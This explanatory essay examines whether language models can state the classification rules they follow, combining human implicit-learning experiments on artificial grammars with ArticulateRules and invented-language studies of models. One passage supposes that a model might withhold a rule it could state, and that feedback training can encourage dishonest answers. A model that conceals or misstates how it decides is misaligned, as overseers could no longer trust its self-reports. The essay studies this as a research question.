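# Eliciting the decision rules that language models use but cannot state

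## Rules, cases and what a language model can say about them

A large language model is a neural network that has learned to predict how a text continues from a very large body of text. It can often sort cases correctly by a rule and yet give a wrong account of that rule, or none, when asked. Researchers therefore need evidence besides the model's own account. They test it on new cases, compare the probabilities it gives to different texts, and read or alter the numbers inside the network. They are looking for the model's decision rule, which is the regularity that accounts for its outputs across a range of inputs, including new ones.

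A small task shows the difficulty. In *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024) gave models strings of five lower-case words or digits, each labelled True or False, and asked them to label a new string without telling them the rule. One rule was "contains the word 'cat' and a digit". Under this rule, "pig dog 4 cat lizard" is True. Replacing "cat" with the Spanish "gato" makes the string False, because the rule requires the word "cat", not just any word for the animal.

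Having the rule, judging a string correctly, and stating the rule or the judgement are three different things. A model has the rule if something inside it makes its labels follow the rule. It judges "pig dog 4 cat lizard" correctly if it internally classifies the string as True. It could do that with a cruder rule, such as "contains a digit", or by luck, since there are only two labels. Even a model that has the rule and judges the string correctly may fail to put either into words.

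### Two kinds of knowledge

The distinction between knowing a rule and knowing that a case fits it comes from psychology experiments in which people learn the grammar of letter strings without being able to describe it. In *Measuring unconscious knowledge*, Dienes and Scott define structural knowledge as knowledge of the structure of the items a person trained on, for example that an M can start a string. Judgement knowledge is knowledge that a particular item, such as MVXVV, has that structure. They leave open the form of structural knowledge, which might consist of whole remembered strings, fragments of strings, rules, or connection strengths in a network.

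Dienes and Scott call each kind of knowledge conscious when the person also has a thought such as "I know that an M can start a string", and unconscious otherwise. Nobody has a way to check a language model for such thoughts, but a more modest test is whether the model can state the knowledge correctly when asked. This test treats judgement knowledge differently. On the psychologists' account, a person who sorts strings better than chance while believing that they are guessing has unconscious judgement knowledge. A model that outputs the right labels has already stated its judgements, whatever it would say about its confidence, so a judgement that it cannot state has to show up somewhere other than in its answers.

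With that change, the two kinds of knowledge give four combinations, which the cat task can illustrate:

| | The model can state the judgement | The model cannot state the judgement |
|---|---|---|
| **The model can state the rule** | It labels "pig dog 4 cat lizard" True and gives the rule as "contains 'cat' and a digit". | It gives the rule correctly but labels strings at chance, although its internal numbers differ between strings that fit and strings that do not. |
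| **The model cannot state the rule** | It labels the strings correctly and gives the rule as "mentions several animals". | It labels at chance and gives no rule, yet assigns a higher probability to strings that fit than to similar strings that do not. |

Native speakers of a language belong in the lower left. *Dancing with Deer* (2025), a paper on grammar and language models, takes the sentence "The house key is on the cabinet" and separates the verb from its subject with a long clause about the key's colour and how it got lost. Speakers still make the verb agree with "key", though they may be unable to identify the rule they are following. They know that "the key are on the cabinet" is wrong, but many can explain only that it sounds wrong. Dienes and Scott call this intuition. When people are unaware of both the structure and the judgement, they feel they are guessing.

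The upper-right combination is the odd one. Dienes and Scott presume that conscious structural knowledge comes with conscious judgement knowledge. For people this is hard to doubt, since anyone who can recite "cat and a digit" can check a string against it. A model that writes out its steps can do the same, so the combination should be rare there too. But a model that must answer immediately in a single word produces the label and the description of the rule in different runs, so the two may not agree.

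Some philosophers and psychologists reject the word "knowledge" for language models. Goddu, Noë and Thompson argue in *LLMs don't know anything* that talking about what language models know treats them as agents when they are only models. The grid can accommodate this objection because it relies only on differences in what a system outputs and in what happens inside it. A reader who dislikes "knows the rule" can substitute "contains something that makes its outputs follow the rule".

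### Why a model may give no correct rule

A model that labels strings well but states a false rule, or none, when asked may not be using the intended rule. It could have memorised the strings it met in training, or it could be following another rule that agrees with the intended one on every string tried so far. In the second case, an accurate report would look like a mistake. For example, the model might answer "contains a digit" because that is the rule it follows, even though the task uses a different one. Sherburn and colleagues allow for this by accepting any stated rule that describes the model's behaviour over a wide range of inputs, including inputs altered to trip it up.

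A model may also have a rule but be unable to put it into words. Training rewards a model for predicting text well, and it does not require the process that produces labels to inform the process that produces descriptions of rules. Recent evidence suggests that some concepts are much harder than others to convey in language. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) had one model label texts according to a prompt, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise. A second model saw only the texts and labels and tried to infer the prompt. The researchers then labelled fresh texts with each prompt and computed the mutual information between the two sets of labels, which is the number of bits one set gives about the other. Comparing the wording of the prompts could have been misleading, because labelled examples carry traces of how the original rule was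 phrased, so the second model can write something that sounds like the rule and still be unable to apply it.

Of some 1,200 concepts, those that depend on a local pattern in the text, such as a surprise ending, passed from one model to another. Spangher and colleagues projected that transfer would level off in more capable models for concepts tied to identity and social groups, such as "comic voice". People showed moderate to high agreement on 76% of the concepts that the models failed on, so the limit seems to lie more in the models than in the concepts. This is only indirect evidence about self-description, because the second model may misinterpret labels that the first applied well, and the first model got its concept from a written prompt. The experiment does establish that labelling well and conveying the concept are different abilities, which need to be measured separately.

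The remaining possibility is that the model could state the rule but withholds it. Withholding here means that the model would output the rule under some other prompt, or after a little further training, but does not under the present one. It need not imply a motive. A company may have instructed the model to keep something confidential, or training may have favoured answers that people like over true ones. Sherburn and colleagues note that training on human feedback can encourage dishonesty, though they regard many of the falsehoods models produce as failures of ability.

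A model that fails to state a rule may lack the rule, be unable to put it into words, or be withholding it. All three can produce the same wrong sentence or refusal, but they predict different results in further tests. If the model lacks the rule, its labels should become inaccurate on suitably altered strings. If it has the rule but cannot state it, its labels should stay accurate and no prompt should elicit the rule. If it is withholding the rule, some prompt should elicit it. The last two explanations are hard to tell apart in practice because researchers cannot try every possible prompt. This is a large part of the case for examining the model's internals.

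### The parts of a model

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, parts of words, single digits or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In the usual design, the transformer, each layer has an attention part, which carries information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position by itself. An activation is the list of numbers the model computes at one layer and one position. The weights are the numbers set by training, which stay fixed while the model runs.

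Each position also has a list of numbers called the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its result to it, and the model computes its prediction of the next token from the stream's final state. This makes the stream a natural place to look for a rule. By the time the model has processed "lizard", attention may have added to the stream at the last position the information that a digit and the word "cat" came earlier, and this information could then influence the label.

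A model's predictions also yield a probability for any whole text, without anyone having to ask it a question. The model reads the text one token at a time, and the probabilities that it gave to the tokens that actually came next are multiplied together:

P(pig dog 4 cat lizard) = P(pig) × P(dog | pig) × P(4 | pig dog) × P(cat | pig dog 4) × P(lizard | pig dog 4 cat)

The bar means "given", and the product is called the string probability. It falls as a text gets longer or its words get rarer, whatever the rule, so it reveals a judgement only when we compare strings matched in length and word rarity.

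A model can learn the cat rule in two ways. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on labelled strings, which changes its weights, and the model then labels new strings without seeing the old ones. In learning from examples in the prompt, the weights stay the same and the model reads the labelled strings as part of its input. A model with sixty labelled strings in its prompt can work out the rule from them when asked, as a person reading them could, so its correct answer tells us little about how it produced its own labels. A fine-tuned model cannot work out the rule this way unless the questioner supplies the strings again.

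Researchers often examine activations with probes and interventions. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read some property from activations, such as whether the string so far contains a digit. If the probe succeeds on new strings, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it to choose the label. An intervention tests whether it does. The researcher changes the activations during a run and checks whether the output changes as predicted. If removing the information about the digit changes the label from True to False, the model was relying on it.

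### What it means to use a rule

In an ordinary computer program, the cat rule could be a line of code that anyone with access could find and read. A neural network has weights instead, and a single weight seldom corresponds to a single rule, so we need to explain in what sense a network uses a rule.

The weakest answer is that the model's behaviour matches the rule. But several rules can match the same behaviour, as Budding (2025) shows in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* with a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs. Its answers may fit "pointy ears mean cat" and "slitted pupils mean cat" equally well. A picture of a dog with slitted pupils could separate those two rules, but other candidates always remain. Sherburn and colleagues make the same point with a made-up word. A model whose labels fit "contains the word 'lizard'" on every test might be using "contains the word 'lizard'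 or 'zyrpluk'". The philosopher W. V. Quine raised this problem against the linguist Noam Chomsky in 1970, asking what makes one grammar the one that guides people's speech if they cannot state it and many grammars fit what they say.

Budding takes an answer from the philosopher Martin Davies, who in 1990 described tacit knowledge as a middle state between matching a rule and having it written down. A system has tacit knowledge of a rule when the rule is not explicit anywhere in the system but describes a structure inside it that plays a causal role. Davies set three conditions, which Budding explains with a toy network that completes sentences about tourist sights with "Paris" or "Berlin".

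Semantic description requires inputs and outputs that mean something, because it groups inputs by their meaning. For example, "The Eiffel Tower is located in" and "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to" are worded differently but depend on the same fact. Language models easily meet this requirement because their inputs and outputs are words.

The most important condition is causal systematicity, which requires that when several inputs share a pattern of meaning, the same internal mechanism leads from each input to its output. Davies calls such a mechanism a causal common factor. The toy network satisfies the condition if a single process handles every sentence about the Eiffel Tower and another handles every sentence about the Brandenburg Gate. A network that had memorised each sentence with its answer would give the same outputs but fail the condition, because each sentence would have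 its own path. The reply to Quine is that the two networks behave alike only until someone intervenes. Altering the common factor changes every answer about the Eiffel Tower, while altering one memorised path changes only one answer.

The cat task works the same way. Suppose a network has one component that registers a digit, whether it is 4 or 7 and whether it comes first or last. Disabling that component should change the label of every True string to False. In a network that had memorised its training strings, comparable damage would flip only one label.

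Syntactic structure connects the other two conditions. Davies uses "syntax" to mean physical properties of the input's representation, not grammar. Inputs that belong together must share such a property, and that property must cause the network to send them to the common factor. Otherwise we could not explain how the network routes a new sentence about the Eiffel Tower to the right mechanism.

Davies thought that neural networks of the relevant kind fail this condition. They represent a word as a pattern spread over many units, and the pattern shifts with context, so "coffee" in "drinking coffee" is represented somewhat differently from "coffee" in "a cup of coffee". If no property is common to all the occurrences, nothing guarantees that one mechanism will handle them all, so causal systematicity fails too. Budding replies that the condition is too strict. Language models give words of similar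 meaning nearby internal vectors, and this closeness can serve the purpose for which Davies required an identical shared property.

That seems right, but closeness comes in degrees, so any tacit knowledge that rests on it must too. Closeness in meaning is also the wrong kind of closeness for some rules. "Gato" and "cat" mean the same thing, but a network that follows the cat rule has to treat them differently. Only experiments on the network can show whether it does so through one mechanism.

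For factual knowledge, Budding relies on experiments by Kevin Meng and colleagues from 2022. They corrupted a model's activations until it no longer completed a sentence about the Eiffel Tower correctly, then restored them piece by piece to see which ones brought the answer back. Those activations were mainly in the MLPs of the middle layers. They then edited the weights there to make the model place the tower in Rome. The change carried over to paraphrases and left most unrelated facts unchanged, roughly as one would expect from altering a common factor.

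The edits worked only roughly, because some failed to carry over and some also changed other facts. Peter Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that edits at other places in the network worked about as well as edits at the places Meng's method had identified. So an edit can succeed without showing where the model stores the fact, and a common factor may be spread over several layers. In the doctoral dissertation *What do language models know when they know language?*, Budding sets out criteria for when an intervention reveals a common factor, and still considers the evidence that some language models have tacit knowledge promising but preliminary.

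## Experiments with people who learn a grammar they cannot describe

The distinction between structural and judgement knowledge grew out of artificial grammar learning, a laboratory task that the psychologist Arthur Reber introduced in 1967. People spend five or ten minutes memorising strings of letters that look more or less random. The experimenter then tells them that rules determined the order of the letters, but not what the rules are, and asks them to sort new strings into those that obey the rules and those that break them. Dienes reports in *Conscious versus unconscious learning of structure* that Reber's participants sorted 60 to 70% of the strings correctly, compared with 50% by chance, but found it hard to describe the rules.

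Abrams and Reber (1988) describe this kind of learning as unconscious and automatic, and the knowledge it produces as abstract and rule-governed. Some critics think that people are aware of more than they manage to say, and some think that people learn something much cruder than a grammar.

### Following a string through a grammar

The rules usually come from a finite-state grammar, which is a network of states joined by arrows, with a letter on each arrow. A string is grammatical if its letters trace a path from the start to an exit. Dienes and Scott used two such grammars, and all the strings they list for Grammar A fit this network:

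| State | Letters that may come next |
|---|---|
| Start | V (go to 1) or X (go to 4) |
| 1 | T (stay at 1) or V (go to 2) |
| 2 | T (go to 3) or M (end) |
| 3 | R (go to 1) or M (end) |
| 4 | M (stay at 4) or X (go to 5) |
| 5 | R (go to 1) or M (end) |

VVTRVM is grammatical. The first V leads to state 1, the second V to state 2, T to state 3, and R back to state 1. The next V leads to state 2 again, and M ends the string. VTRRM, which comes from Grammar B, fails at the third letter. V leads to state 1 and T stays there, but state 1 has no arrow for R.

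Participants never see the network. After training, their structural knowledge might cover part of it, or only the fact that some strings started with VV.

### Comparing confidence with accuracy

Reber's evidence that people lacked conscious knowledge was their own description of the rules at the end of the experiment. In *Subjective measures of unconscious knowledge*, Dienes gives reasons to distrust such descriptions. People may have forgotten what they were thinking, or may keep quiet about a rule they are unsure of. Someone who sorted strings by their resemblance to remembered ones may not mention it because they believe the experimenter wants to hear about rules. In each case, the description would leave out knowledge that the person was aware of using.

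Psychologists can avoid much of this by asking people after every judgement how confident they are. Any knowledge that people are aware of using should raise their confidence, whatever its content, so the experimenter does not have to guess what to ask about. Two tests use these ratings.

The guessing criterion applies only to the answers that a person calls guesses. If those answers are right more often than expected by chance, the person has knowledge without being aware of it.

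The zero-correlation criterion compares confidence with accuracy across all of a person's answers. People who can tell when they know and when they are guessing should be more confident when they are right. One measure of this is the Chan difference score:

Chan difference = average confidence when correct − average confidence when wrong

Someone who averages 70% confidence on correct answers and 62% on wrong ones scores 8. If both averages are 66%, the score is zero, however accurate the person is. Under this criterion, a score of zero is a sign of unconscious knowledge. The two criteria often indicate both conscious and unconscious knowledge in the same person, because most learners are aware of only some of what they know.

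Both criteria test only whether people are aware of their judgement knowledge. The rating expresses a person's confidence that a string is grammatical, and they can have that confidence without knowing what makes it grammatical. Native speakers are confident and usually right about sentences like "the key are on the cabinet". Neither criterion would detect unconscious knowledge in these speakers, even if they could not state the rule of agreement.

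### Asking for the basis of each answer

Dienes and Scott filled this gap in 2005 by asking people, after each judgement, what they had based it on. "Guess" meant that they might as well have flipped a coin. "Intuition" meant that they had some confidence but no idea why the answer was right. "Rules" meant that they had used a rule they could state if asked, and "memory" meant that they had remembered all or part of a training string. People rarely chose a further option, knowledge from before the experiment. Dienes and Scott counted guess and intuition answers as signs of unconscious structural knowledge, and rules and memory answers as signs that the knowledge was at least partly conscious.

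People do not have to state the rule, so those who fear getting it wrong can still report that they have one. But the experimenter never learns whether a person who ticks "rules" could state any.

In Experiment 1, 12 volunteers trained on Grammar A and 13 on Grammar B. Each saw 18 strings, one at a time for five seconds, and copied them down. Everyone then sorted the same 58 strings twice. Half the strings came from each grammar, so those that were grammatical for one group were ungrammatical for the other. A general preference for certain strings, such as those with repeated letters, would therefore help one group as much as it hurt the other.

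People sorted 64% of the strings correctly (67% the first time through and 61% the second). They attributed 81% of their answers to guessing or intuition and 19% to rules or memory. Accuracy was 65% when they reported unconscious structural knowledge and 76% when they reported conscious structural knowledge, though only 15 people gave enough answers of both kinds for this comparison. Even the answers that people called pure guesses were more accurate than chance. The share of guesses did not fall over the 116 judgements, contrary to some psychologists' suggestion that guesses turn into intuitions as people get used to a grammar.

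People might tick these boxes arbitrarily, so Dienes and Scott checked whether the reports predicted a difference in behaviour. Reber had argued that conscious knowledge leads people to repeat their mistakes. Someone who applies a false rule will misjudge the same string every time, whereas someone with only a vague leaning may get it wrong once and right the next time.

Each string appeared twice, so the researchers could count how often a person misjudged it both times. They compared this with the average of two other counts: right then wrong, and wrong then right. If people answer at random, the two figures should be equal. Double errors exceeded that average by more when people attributed both answers to rules or memory than when they attributed both to guessing or intuition. Ignorance cannot explain the larger excess, because people were more accurate overall when they reported rules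 or memory. The comparison included only ten people.

### Disrupting conscious learning

Experiment 2 was designed to change how much conscious knowledge people acquired. Eighty people saw 15 strings three times each. Half were told to memorise the strings and half to search for the rules behind them. Half of each group also had to call out random numbers in time with a metronome, which occupies working memory, the capacity to hold and manipulate a few things in mind. In the test, people judged each string, rated their confidence from 50 to 100%, and reported the basis of their answer.

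Overall accuracy was 66%, and neither the instructions nor the random numbers changed it significantly. The confidence tests showed no difference between the groups either. Across all participants, both criteria were met, with the usual mixed results. People were right 57% of the time when they gave 50% confidence, and their confidence averaged 69% on correct answers and 66% on wrong ones.

The groups did differ in what they said their answers were based on. Calling out numbers cut the share of answers attributed to rules from 22 to 11% among the memorisers and from 31 to 15% among the rule searchers. The combined share attributed to rules or memory also fell, from 49 to 40%, and memorising instead of searching for rules raised the share attributed to guesses or intuition from 50 to 60%. The evidence for these last two shifts is weaker, because they are statistically significant only when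 tested for a change in the predicted direction.

Accuracy showed a similar split. Answers that people attributed to guessing or intuition were about 60% correct in every group. Answers attributed to rules or memory were generally above 70% correct, but fell to 60% among people who searched for rules while calling out numbers. This would be expected if searching for rules needs working memory and the learning behind guesses and intuition needs much less.

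People in the experiment did the random-number task during training, so the result concerns acquiring knowledge rather than applying it. Dienes places the task in the test phase in later reviews. A separate 1995 experiment by Dienes and colleagues tested application by having people call out numbers during the test. Dienes reports that this lowered accuracy on answers given with some confidence but not on answers that people believed were guesses.

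### Can we trust what people report?

A person who has a faint idea of the answer may still call it a guess. If enough people do this, their "guesses" will beat chance without any unconscious knowledge. This may have happened in the second experiment, where people who ticked "guess" gave an average confidence of 56%, although the instructions had defined a guess as having no basis. When Dienes and Scott kept only the guesses made with exactly 50% confidence, accuracy was still 57%, a small but significant margin above chance.

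A 2010 betting task by Dienes and Anil Seth provides a better reply. After judging a string, people shuffled two cards, one of which had a reward printed on its back, and picked one. They then bet on either their judgement or the card. They won the reward if the bet succeeded and lost nothing if it failed, so anyone with even slight confidence in their judgement should have bet on it. Dienes reports that when people bet on the card instead, their judgements were still correct about 60% of the time. Reluctance to claim knowledge can't easily explain this, because betting on the card lowered their chance of winning the reward.

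The zero-correlation criterion works better for cautious people. Someone who says "guess" too readily will still say it less often when right, if they can tell when they are right. But if a person's conscious and unconscious knowledge happen to be equally accurate, confidence will not follow accuracy, and the criterion will miss the conscious knowledge. Noisy ratings will also hide a real relation. Richard Tunney and David Shanks found a relation when people rated their confidence as high or low, but none when people used a scale from 50 to 100%. Dienes later compared six scales and found no consistent difference in sensitivity, so a single result of zero deserves some caution.

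Later studies further support people's reports of whether they used rules or intuition. Dienes, surveying this work, estimates that 70% of answers typically come from unconscious structural knowledge, with accuracy around 65%. Andy Mealor found that people took longer over answers they attributed to unconscious structural knowledge, even after allowing for confidence. Riccardo Pedersini found that skin conductance differed between right and wrong answers, and that the pattern for guesses and intuitions was very different from the pattern for rules and memories. Most of this evidence comes from Dienes's collaborators and colleagues at Sussex. Outside that group, Williams and Xue (2024), in *Learning without awareness revisited and reconsidered*, taught people a partly artificial language in which the choice of determiner, a word like "the", depended on whether the noun named something living.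 People who neither reported nor recognised the rule still chose the right determiner more often than chance in new contexts.

In a 2026 experiment on learning rhythms, *Perceptual Temporal Structure Supports Rhythm Learning and Enhances Theta Oscillations*, participants beat chance on answers they attributed to guessing or to rules, but not on answers they attributed to intuition. This is hard to explain if intuition means knowing that one knows something without knowing what it is, because those answers should then have been at least as accurate as guesses.

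*Consciousness seeks simplicity* raises a more basic doubt, that people may build their reports afterwards as a kind of theory about their own unconscious knowledge. In two grammar experiments, which used sequences of letters, faces or body movements, repetitions within the test sequences triggered what the paper calls illusory awareness. So a person could report using a rule because a string looks simple, even if they judged it in some other way. The differences that Dienes and Scott found would still stand, but there would be less reason to treat an individual report as direct evidence of what the person knows.

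### Grammars or fragments

Grammar A illustrates the objection that people learn something cruder than a grammar. None of its strings contains RR, because R always leads to state 1, where only T or V can follow. Anyone who has noticed that RR never appears can reject VTRRM without knowing the network. But VTRVM also breaks the grammar, and each of its letter pairs (VT, TR, RV and VM) occurs in the grammatical string VVTRVM. A person who knew only which pairs were allowed would therefore accept VTRVM.

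Dulany, Carlson and Dewey proposed in *A case of syntactical learning and judgment* (1984) that people rely on many small conscious rules. They asked people to underline the part of a string that made it grammatical, or cross out the part that made it ungrammatical. The marked parts predicted people's judgements, with no significant remainder for an unconscious grammar to explain.

*Synthetic Grammar Learning* (Perruchet and Pacteau, 1990) tested the idea more directly. In its first experiment, one group studied 20 whole strings and another studied only pairs of letters taken from those strings, so the second group had no chance to learn the grammar as a whole. Both groups then judged whole strings. Only the first group could have spotted an illegal first letter. On the strings without one, the first group got 59% right and the second got 61%. All but one of the 50 different test strings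 (VRRRM) could be classified correctly from their letter pairs and first letter.

The second experiment included many strings like that one. All the participants studied whole strings. Some of the ungrammatical test strings contained an illegal pair, and others had a legal pair in the wrong place. Perruchet and Pacteau subtracted how often people rejected grammatical strings from how often they rejected ungrammatical ones, so random answers would score zero. The score was 20 points for illegal pairs and 7 for misplaced ones. People had learned a little about position, mostly at the start of the string, but much less than the full grammar contains.

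In the third experiment, a separate group of people studied the strings and rated how sure they were that each of the 25 possible pairs had appeared in them. Perruchet and Pacteau then simulated a learner who rejects any string containing an unrecognised pair. On the first experiment's test, the simulation scored 19 points, close to the 17 that people had scored. The researchers concluded that conscious knowledge of pairs is enough to explain performance in the standard task.

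The evidence is much stronger for the first part of that conclusion than for the second. Pairs do explain most of what people achieve with grammars like these. It is less certain that people are aware of using the pairs, because different people rated the pairs and judged the strings, so the match holds only between averages. Dienes also objects that recognising something shows that a person has knowledge, but not whether they are aware of it. More recently, *The Reports of My Death Are Greatly Exaggerated* has argued that people can learn letter pairs unconsciously. Dienes and Scott's results hold even if people learned pairs instead of rules, because they left open what form structural knowledge takes.

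Testing whether people learn abstract rules requires materials other than strings from a finite-state grammar. Ling, Zheng and colleagues (2018) point out in *Cross-cultural differences in implicit learning of chunks versus symmetries* that the fragments such a grammar allows capture most of its structure, so success with one cannot show whether people learned rules or fragments. They used strings of ten Chinese syllables, whose tones fall into two types, level and oblique. The sixth syllable had to have the opposite tone type to the first, the seventh to the second, and so on. Grammatical and ungrammatical test strings contained fragments that had been equally common in training, and no test string repeated its elements in the same pattern as a training string.

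Chinese participants judged 54% of the strings correctly and Western participants 53%, both reliably above chance. Using the four reports of Dienes and Scott, Ling and colleagues concluded that people had learned the rule unconsciously. Accuracy this low means they had learned it only weakly.

Rohrmeier, Fu and Dienes (2012), in *Implicit Learning of Recursive Context-Free Grammars*, reached a similar conclusion using artificial sentences with one clause inside another, as in "The dog, who chased the cat, who caught the mouse, barked", where "dog" and "barked" belong together despite the words between them. People unconsciously learned such relations between classes of words, beyond what they could have learned from neighbouring words alone. So people can learn more than fragments without being aware of it, but a good score on an ordinary letter grammar does not show that they have.

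### Using these tests on a language model

Researchers have begun to repeat grammar-learning experiments on language models, as in *Implicit In-Context Learning* (2025). The parts of the method that concern the strings transfer easily. Training two models on different grammars and testing both on the same strings guards against a general preference for some strings, just as it does with people. Balancing the fragments is at least as important, because a model trained to predict the next token can easily learn which tokens tend to follow which.

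A researcher can also compare a model's stated confidence with its accuracy by asking for a percentage after each label and computing the Chan difference. A score near zero would mean that the percentages carry no information about when the labels are right. A positive score is harder to interpret, because the model might give lower percentages to long or unusual strings, which an outside observer could also expect to be difficult. As with people, the score would concern the judgement that a string fits and would not show whether the model can state the rule.

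The guessing criterion transfers less well to models. It works in people only if those who say "guess" believe they do not know the answer, and the card bet checks this by giving them a reason to act on any confidence they have. A model can output "guess" because people often write that when they sort odd strings of letters. Offering it a bet in the prompt gives it no reason to act on its confidence, unless training has made winning such bets influence its outputs.

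A model's "intuition" answer is also a self-report, so it has the same weakness. Dienes and Scott checked whether people's answers predicted something else, such as repeated errors, and a model's answers would need a similar check. But a model that always outputs its most probable label gives the same label whenever it receives the same prompt, so all its errors repeat, whatever kind of knowledge produced them. Researchers would therefore have to reword the prompt or reorder its examples between the two attempts, and then see whether errors persist more often when the model reports a rule than when it reports an intuition.

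## Experiments in which models follow a rule and are asked to state it

Researchers need to be fairly sure which rule a model follows before they ask whether it can state that rule. Sherburn and colleagues built ArticulateRules, the set of tasks that includes the cat rule, with this in mind. They had done most of the work by June 2023, a few months after OpenAI released GPT-4, and compared that model with OpenAI's older GPT-3 models. Models have since become much better at stating rules, but it is still hard to tell whether a correct statement describes the rule the model actually used.

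### ArticulateRules

ArticulateRules has 29 rule functions. Each is a template, such as "contains the word W and a digit", that gives a different rule for each word put in place of W. Other templates include "ends with the word W", "does not contain the word W" and "words are in alphabetical order".

Ordinary strings don't fully specify some of these rules. If "dog" always appears in lower case, the examples don't show whether "DOG" counts. Sherburn and colleagues therefore altered strings in 15 ways, including changing capitals, misspelling words, putting spaces between letters, swapping in synonyms, and replacing a whole string with an instruction to label it True. A model that labels the altered strings correctly is probably following a rule close to the intended one.

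Each of the three tests began with a list of labelled strings. In the first, the model labelled a new string. In the second, it chose between two descriptions, only one of which fitted all the labels. In the third, it wrote its own description. According to the prompt, the pattern was simple and could be explained in plain English.

In the first round, the models learned from 64 labelled strings in the prompt, half of them altered. The researchers then looked at the three rule functions on which each model labelled ordinary strings best. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the models in order of size as far as it is known:

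| Model | Labelling ordinary strings | Labelling altered strings | Choosing the rule | Writing the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 96 | 82 | 51 | 0 |
| Babbage | 92 | 73 | 51 | 0 |
| Curie | 94 | 76 | 44 | 1 |
| GPT-3 | 99 | 90 | 45 | 7 |
| GPT-4 | 100 | 93 | 100 | 72 |

GPT-3 labelled strings almost as well as GPT-4 but chose descriptions no better than chance and rarely wrote a correct one. The comparison is a little uneven because the three best rules could differ between models. The researchers read 200 of the 480 descriptions by hand and found that every wrong one contradicted strings in the prompt, so GPT-3's wrong descriptions were not accurate reports of some unexpected rule.

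They then fine-tuned GPT-3 to try to give it a firmer grasp of the rules. They trained it on 300 ordinary labelling problems, kept ten rule functions it had mastered, and trained it on 500 problems with altered strings. It then labelled more than 90% of both ordinary and altered strings correctly for each of the ten. When asked to write the rules, it got none right in 200 attempts. Each prompt included 32 labelled strings, and the researchers had found that 16 were enough for a person to work out even the hardest rules.

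The fine-tuned model chose the right description more than half the time for six of the ten rule functions. For "does not start with the word W", it was right only 8% of the time. Random choices would be right about half the time, so the model must have systematically preferred the wrong description. Sherburn and colleagues warn that a model might choose whichever option most resembles the strings, which could produce such a score.

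Finally, they trained the model on correct descriptions of nine rule functions and tested it on the tenth, repeating this for each of the ten. Accuracy stayed at 0% for seven functions. It rose to 5% for "contains the word W", 15% for "contains the word W and a digit", and 40% for a rule about two words in alphabetical order. The wrong descriptions often mentioned the right word. For example, when the rule was that strings must end with "sharp", the model wrote that the input contained "sharp" and a noun.

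Sherburn and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may have added little more than a simple classifier that turns the model's last activations into a label. The model might then be unable to describe what the classifier does, but they did not test this. It is also unclear how fully the model learned the rules. When the researchers left one kind of alteration out of training and tested the model on it, accuracy passed 90% on all ten rules for injected instructions, on six for inserted spaces, and on three for added formatting marks. So the model may have learned only an approximation of the rules, though the researchers would also have accepted an accurate description of that approximation.

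### Invented languages

Each rule in ArticulateRules fits into a short English sentence. The patterns that psychologists use to study implicit learning are often harder to describe. In *Implicit In-Context Learning*, Xiaomeng Ma and Qihui Xu repeated three experiments with artificial languages on two OpenAI models, the general-purpose gpt-4o and o3-mini, which is trained for explicit reasoning. After each test, they asked the models about what they had learned.

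In the first experiment, the models read short passages containing nine invented nouns. In one version, five nouns formed the plural with "-ka" and four had endings of their own. In the other, three took "-ka" and six did not. The models then supplied plurals for six new nouns. Adults in the original experiment used "-ka" 65% of the time in the first version and 52% in the second. The figures were 76% and 57% for o3-mini, and 42% and 5% for gpt-4o.

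When asked how it had decided, o3-mini named "-ka" as the regular ending in 10 of 15 runs of the first version and 7 of 15 runs of the second. gpt-4o reported a regular pattern in six runs of the first version and two of the second, but never correctly identified the ending. In the first version, it often used "-ka" on new nouns without being able to name it as the rule. This is only weak evidence that gpt-4o was following a rule it could not state, because about three-quarters of the plurals in its passages ended in "-ka", and picking endings at random from those passages would have produced "-ka" more often than gpt-4o did.

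In the second experiment, each sentence had two phrases, each with a marker word followed by a content word. A marker could go only with its own class of content words. For example, "alt deech erd hift" was correct, but "alt hift erd deech" was not. After reading 24 correct sentences, the models judged 96 more.

gpt-4o accepted about 60% of the correct sentences and none of the incorrect ones, even those that broke only the rule about pairing. Yet when questioned, it could not say which markers went with which content words, and it failed to repair sentences with the wrong pairing. It seems to have had judgement knowledge without being able to state the structure behind it. That structure need not have been the grammar, however. The model could have made the same judgements by checking whether it had seen each marker next to that content word before, much as people can reject letter strings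 that contain unfamiliar pairs.

o3-mini rejected nearly every sentence. In several runs it explained that it had found no general rule and had required a sentence to match one of the examples. It could repair almost all the faulty sentences, but did so by referring back to particular training sentences. Its account fits its behaviour well. It failed to state the grammar because it was not using the grammar, so its answer may have been an accurate report of the cruder rule that it did use.

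The third experiment used letter strings from two finite-state grammars. The models judged 120 strings and received feedback on each answer. Both models improved with practice. They judged strings from the simpler grammar more accurately, and afterwards they also answered more questions about that grammar correctly. The models' ability to describe a grammar therefore seemed to match their ability to use it, but the strings and correct labels were still in their input, so they could have worked out their answers by rereading them. People cannot do this once the strings are gone.

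### Stating the rule before or after the label

A model's statement can also affect the labels it is supposed to explain. This complicates a result from Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*. They described objects to models in words, such as "medium blue rectangle", and asked which ones belonged to an unnamed category. After each set of one to five objects, they gave the model the correct labels.

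Of the 112 rules, 34 were propositional, meaning they combined features of a single object using "and", "or" and "not", as in "circle or blue". The other 78 needed first-order logic because they referred to other objects in the set, as in "same color as another object". When GPT-4 only had to label objects, it got 98.7% right in the last quarter of the propositional tasks, compared with 93% for people. On the first-order rules, it got 74% right and people got 79%.

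Loo and colleagues then had GPT-4 write down its rule before labelling each set. They converted the rules into code, which gave the same labels as the model 96.3% of the time on the propositional tasks. But by the end of the examples, GPT-4's rule was equivalent to the true one for only 44.1% of the propositional rules and none of the first-order rules. When the true rule was "blue or small", GPT-4 settled on small triangles or rectangles, which fitted 70% of the labels it had seen.

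Loo and colleagues conclude that the stated rules and the labels most likely come from a common representation inside the model. A simpler possibility is that GPT-4 read the rule it had just written and applied it. Writing the rule first lowered GPT-4's accuracy on the last quarter from 98.7% to 93.4% for propositional rules and from 73.7% to 68.7% for first-order rules, which gives some reason to take this possibility seriously. If GPT-4 wrote the same rules it used when labelling silently, there is no obvious reason why writing them down should make it less accurate, although the extra task may have disrupted its labelling.

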